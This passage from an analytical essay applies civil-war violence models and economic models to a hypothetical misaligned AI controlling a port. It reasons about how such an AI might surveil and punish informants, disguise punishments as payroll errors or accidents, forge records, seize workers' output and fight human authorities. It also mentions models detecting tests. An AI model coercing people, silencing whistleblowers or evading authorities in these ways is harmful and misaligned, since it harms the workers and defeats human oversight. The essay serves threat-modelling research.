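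The risk also depends on whom a worker reports. If the worker names one of the AI's human helpers, the helper's family can retaliate by naming the worker to the AI, as in the two-villager game. Reporting the AI itself leaves no bereaved family to retaliate, so the main danger is that the AI or another copy of it works out who made the report.

The expectation that an AI will take over could silence people long before it has much local power. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, possibly in sudden jumps. In an earlier example, a villager in zone 2 kept quiet if the chance of the village soon passing to zone 4 was above about 22 percent. Workers who expected the AI to take over might likewise say nothing, even in a port that the authorities still largely controlled. The original model does not include such expectations.

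### An AI that needs no informants

An AI that could read the port's messages and watch its cameras might identify informants without anyone denouncing them, and better identification can move violence towards parity. It might also be much better at checking accusations, which Kalyvas says requires an efficient bureaucracy. In Kenya, the British had several hooded informers look at each suspect, expecting two or three to recognise any real rebel. An officer who described the method called it laborious. An AI could easily compare an accusation with years of messages.

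The short model by Kikuta and colleagues shows how this might change the curve. Suppose the AI's chance of picking the right suspect no longer depends on how much control it has, and the values that made parity peaceful in the earlier example stay the same. The AI then punishes its suspect if that chance is above 67 percent, and workers inform if their chance of being caught is at most 80 percent.

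| Chance of identifying an informant | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | Workers inform and the AI punishes nobody |
| 75% everywhere | Workers inform and the AI punishes suspects, whatever its level of control |
| 90% everywhere | Nobody informs |
| 90% everywhere, but the chance of reaching a suspect equals the AI's control | Punishment becomes more common until control reaches 89%, then stops |

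In the first three rows, control makes no difference, so there is no peak. The last row is more realistic, since an AI may know who talked but have no way to reach them. It can punish half of its suspects at 50 percent control and four-fifths at 80 percent. Above 89 percent control, an informant's chance of being both identified and reached exceeds 80 percent, so workers stop informing.

In the last case, selective violence therefore still peaks under dominant control (zone 4), even though nobody denounces anyone, but it now also occurs at parity (zone 3). So the prediction about zone 4 is more robust than the prediction about zone 3, at least for an AI that identifies people well but still struggles to reach them.

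### Backlash and dependence on people

An AI might also care little about the anger it causes. In the short model, if *s* (the loss from a successful defection) is 0.3, reducing *c* (the penalty for harming an innocent person) from 0.6 to 0.03 lowers the certainty the AI needs from 67 percent to 9 percent. It would then punish people on very weak evidence. Kikuta and colleagues similarly conclude that human armed groups become less selective in their violence when they lose less by using it.

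But an AI with only partial control would have good reason to fear backlash, because human authorities could still cut its power or take back its systems. It might therefore disguise punishments as payroll errors or accidents. That would reduce the backlash but also weaken the deterrent. The Viet Cong pinned lists of alleged crimes to the bodies of people they killed. If a port worker's account froze for no apparent reason, the other workers might not realise that informing was dangerous.

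Forgery could give an AI another option, which is to choose victims at random while appearing to choose them for what they did. Kalyvas credits the sociologist Diego Gambetta with the point that this would be ideal for an armed actor, but he thinks it is rarely practical because making the choices look credible takes so much administrative work. An AI that could fabricate messages and payment records might be able to do that work with little effort, although the victims' friends could still expose blatant mistakes.

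The analogy is much weaker if the AI hardly needs people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about small groups using AI to seize power, describes AI systems that could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. Informants would be less of a threat to a misaligned AI with the same abilities. If *s* is only 0.05 and *c* is 0.6, the AI has to be 92 percent sure it has the right person before punishing anyone, and no worker would inform at such a high risk of capture.

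The short model then predicts no punishment at any level of control, but this prediction covers only harm meant to stop people from informing. An AI that doesn't need people might still kill them because they are in its way, and the five-zone model would not predict where.

### Systems instead of land

Goldstein points out that territory may matter little to AIs. Their data centres may be inside human cities, and their strength need not fade with distance as an army's does. A researcher would therefore have to measure control over particular systems, or even particular people. If an AI fully controlled a port worker's pay and the police fully controlled whether the worker went to jail, averaging the two would make control look evenly shared, even though the two sides share control of neither. A better measure would record who can lock each system and whether the other side can unlock it.

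A password reset could also transfer control of a system much faster than a garrison can move. If the inspectors held the payroll system on Monday and lost it on Tuesday, workers would have little time to feel safe enough to inform.

According to Goldstein, AIs may also have no civilians or hostages, which would remove some of the usual reasons for restraint. In Binh Nghia, fear of retaliation protected families on both sides. The AI's human helpers would have relatives, so similar restraint might develop among the people on both sides. But that restraint wouldn't protect anyone from the AI unless the AI valued its helpers.

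### Thompson's model of theft and flight

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) assumes a much stronger AI, which no government can punish. The AI places no value on human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. Thompson argues that it may still leave people with part of their output. If they can move to an area run by a rival AI, taking everything will drive many of them away and reduce what the first AI can take later.

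The AI chooses between taking everything and "skimming", which leaves people enough to make them stay. Thompson's model uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets in each period if it skims.
- *s* is what it gets in each later period if it takes everything and people flee.
- *δ* is the value the AI places on a gain next period, compared with the same gain now.

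Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *sδ*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore skims if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20. The AI skims if *δ* is at least 40/80, or 0.5. If fewer people can leave, so *s* rises to 50, *δ* has to be at least 40/50, or 0.8. The easier it is for people to leave, the less patience the AI needs to treat them relatively well.

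Thompson uses the same inequality for people trapped under a single AI. Taking everything still reduces the AI's later income, because people who expect to lose their output produce less. Even if the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, people can threaten to produce no more than they need to live. A sufficiently patient AI would then do better to pay them in advance. The worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

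This usefully corrects the assumption that a powerful, misaligned AI would necessarily take everything. However, the threat to stop producing requires many people to act together, and an AI that could punish them one at a time might break the strike. Thompson also argues that a stronger AI would still gain from human labour, because it could spend its own time on harder problems, but people's output might still not be worth the land and energy they use. If an AI needs nothing from people, Thompson falls back on the argument that they might pay it to limit the harm it does.

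Partial control also undermines the argument for patience. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan, but an AI may still expect to lose a particular place. Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and there is a 50 percent chance each period that human authorities will retake the port and the AI will get nothing more from it. A gain next period is then worth only 0.45 as much as one now, which is below the 0.5 needed in the first example, so the AI takes everything now.

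Extended in this way, Thompson's model also predicts that an AI will treat people badly where its control is insecure. But in Thompson's model the AI is grabbing what it can and will take from anyone with something valuable, whereas in the five-zone model it is trying to stop defection and will concentrate on suspected informants.

### Goldstein on war between AIs and humans

Goldstein asks why AIs and humans would fight instead of making a deal. He uses Fearon's model, which Kikuta and colleagues combined with the five-zone model, to look for things that could prevent a deal. One is disagreement about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what the two sides are fighting over, and each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each will then demand at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, and no deal can give both that much.

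Goldstein thinks such disagreements are particularly likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this, reporting that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Growing capabilities also make promises less credible. Humans may attack early because they expect the AIs to abandon any deal once the AIs grow stronger, and the AIs may attack first because they expect humans to attack.

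These arguments concern whether a war starts and how far it escalates, not which port workers would suffer. The two approaches could still be combined. If sharing the port means constantly hunting for informants, an AI might prefer to fight for all of it or give it up, as the armies do in the combined model.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly about what would happen if human authorities regained some access to a port that the AI had fully controlled.

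| Account | Who suffers most | When treatment gets worse | After the authorities regain some access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-zone model | Suspected informants | The AI is dominant but insecure | The AI punishes more individuals |
| Thompson | Anyone with something worth taking | People can't leave, or the AI becomes impatient | The AI takes less from everyone if leaving is now easier, but more if it expects to lose the port |
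| Goldstein | People caught in a war | Capabilities jump, or the sides disagree about who would win | No clear prediction |
| An AI that doesn't need people | Anyone in its way | Its projects expand | Little change |

More than one account could be right. If the authorities reopened a road out of the port, the AI might take less of the workers' pay so that they would stay, while dismissing more people it suspected of informing. An observer who recorded only average pay would miss the rise in dismissals.

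The port could also provide evidence about why the AI's human allies helped it. If they helped mainly because of its power over them, most should stop soon after it lost that power. People who were sincerely committed to it should continue, at least in secret. Some of the others could continue for a while out of habit, so the observer would need to follow them for months.

Reports of punishment would probably rise when the inspectors returned, even if the AI's behaviour stayed the same, because workers could then complain. Phone coverage may have had a similar effect on reports of violence in Africa. Records of dismissals and frozen accounts from before and after the inspectors' return would be better evidence than complaints, if someone had kept copies the AI could not alter.
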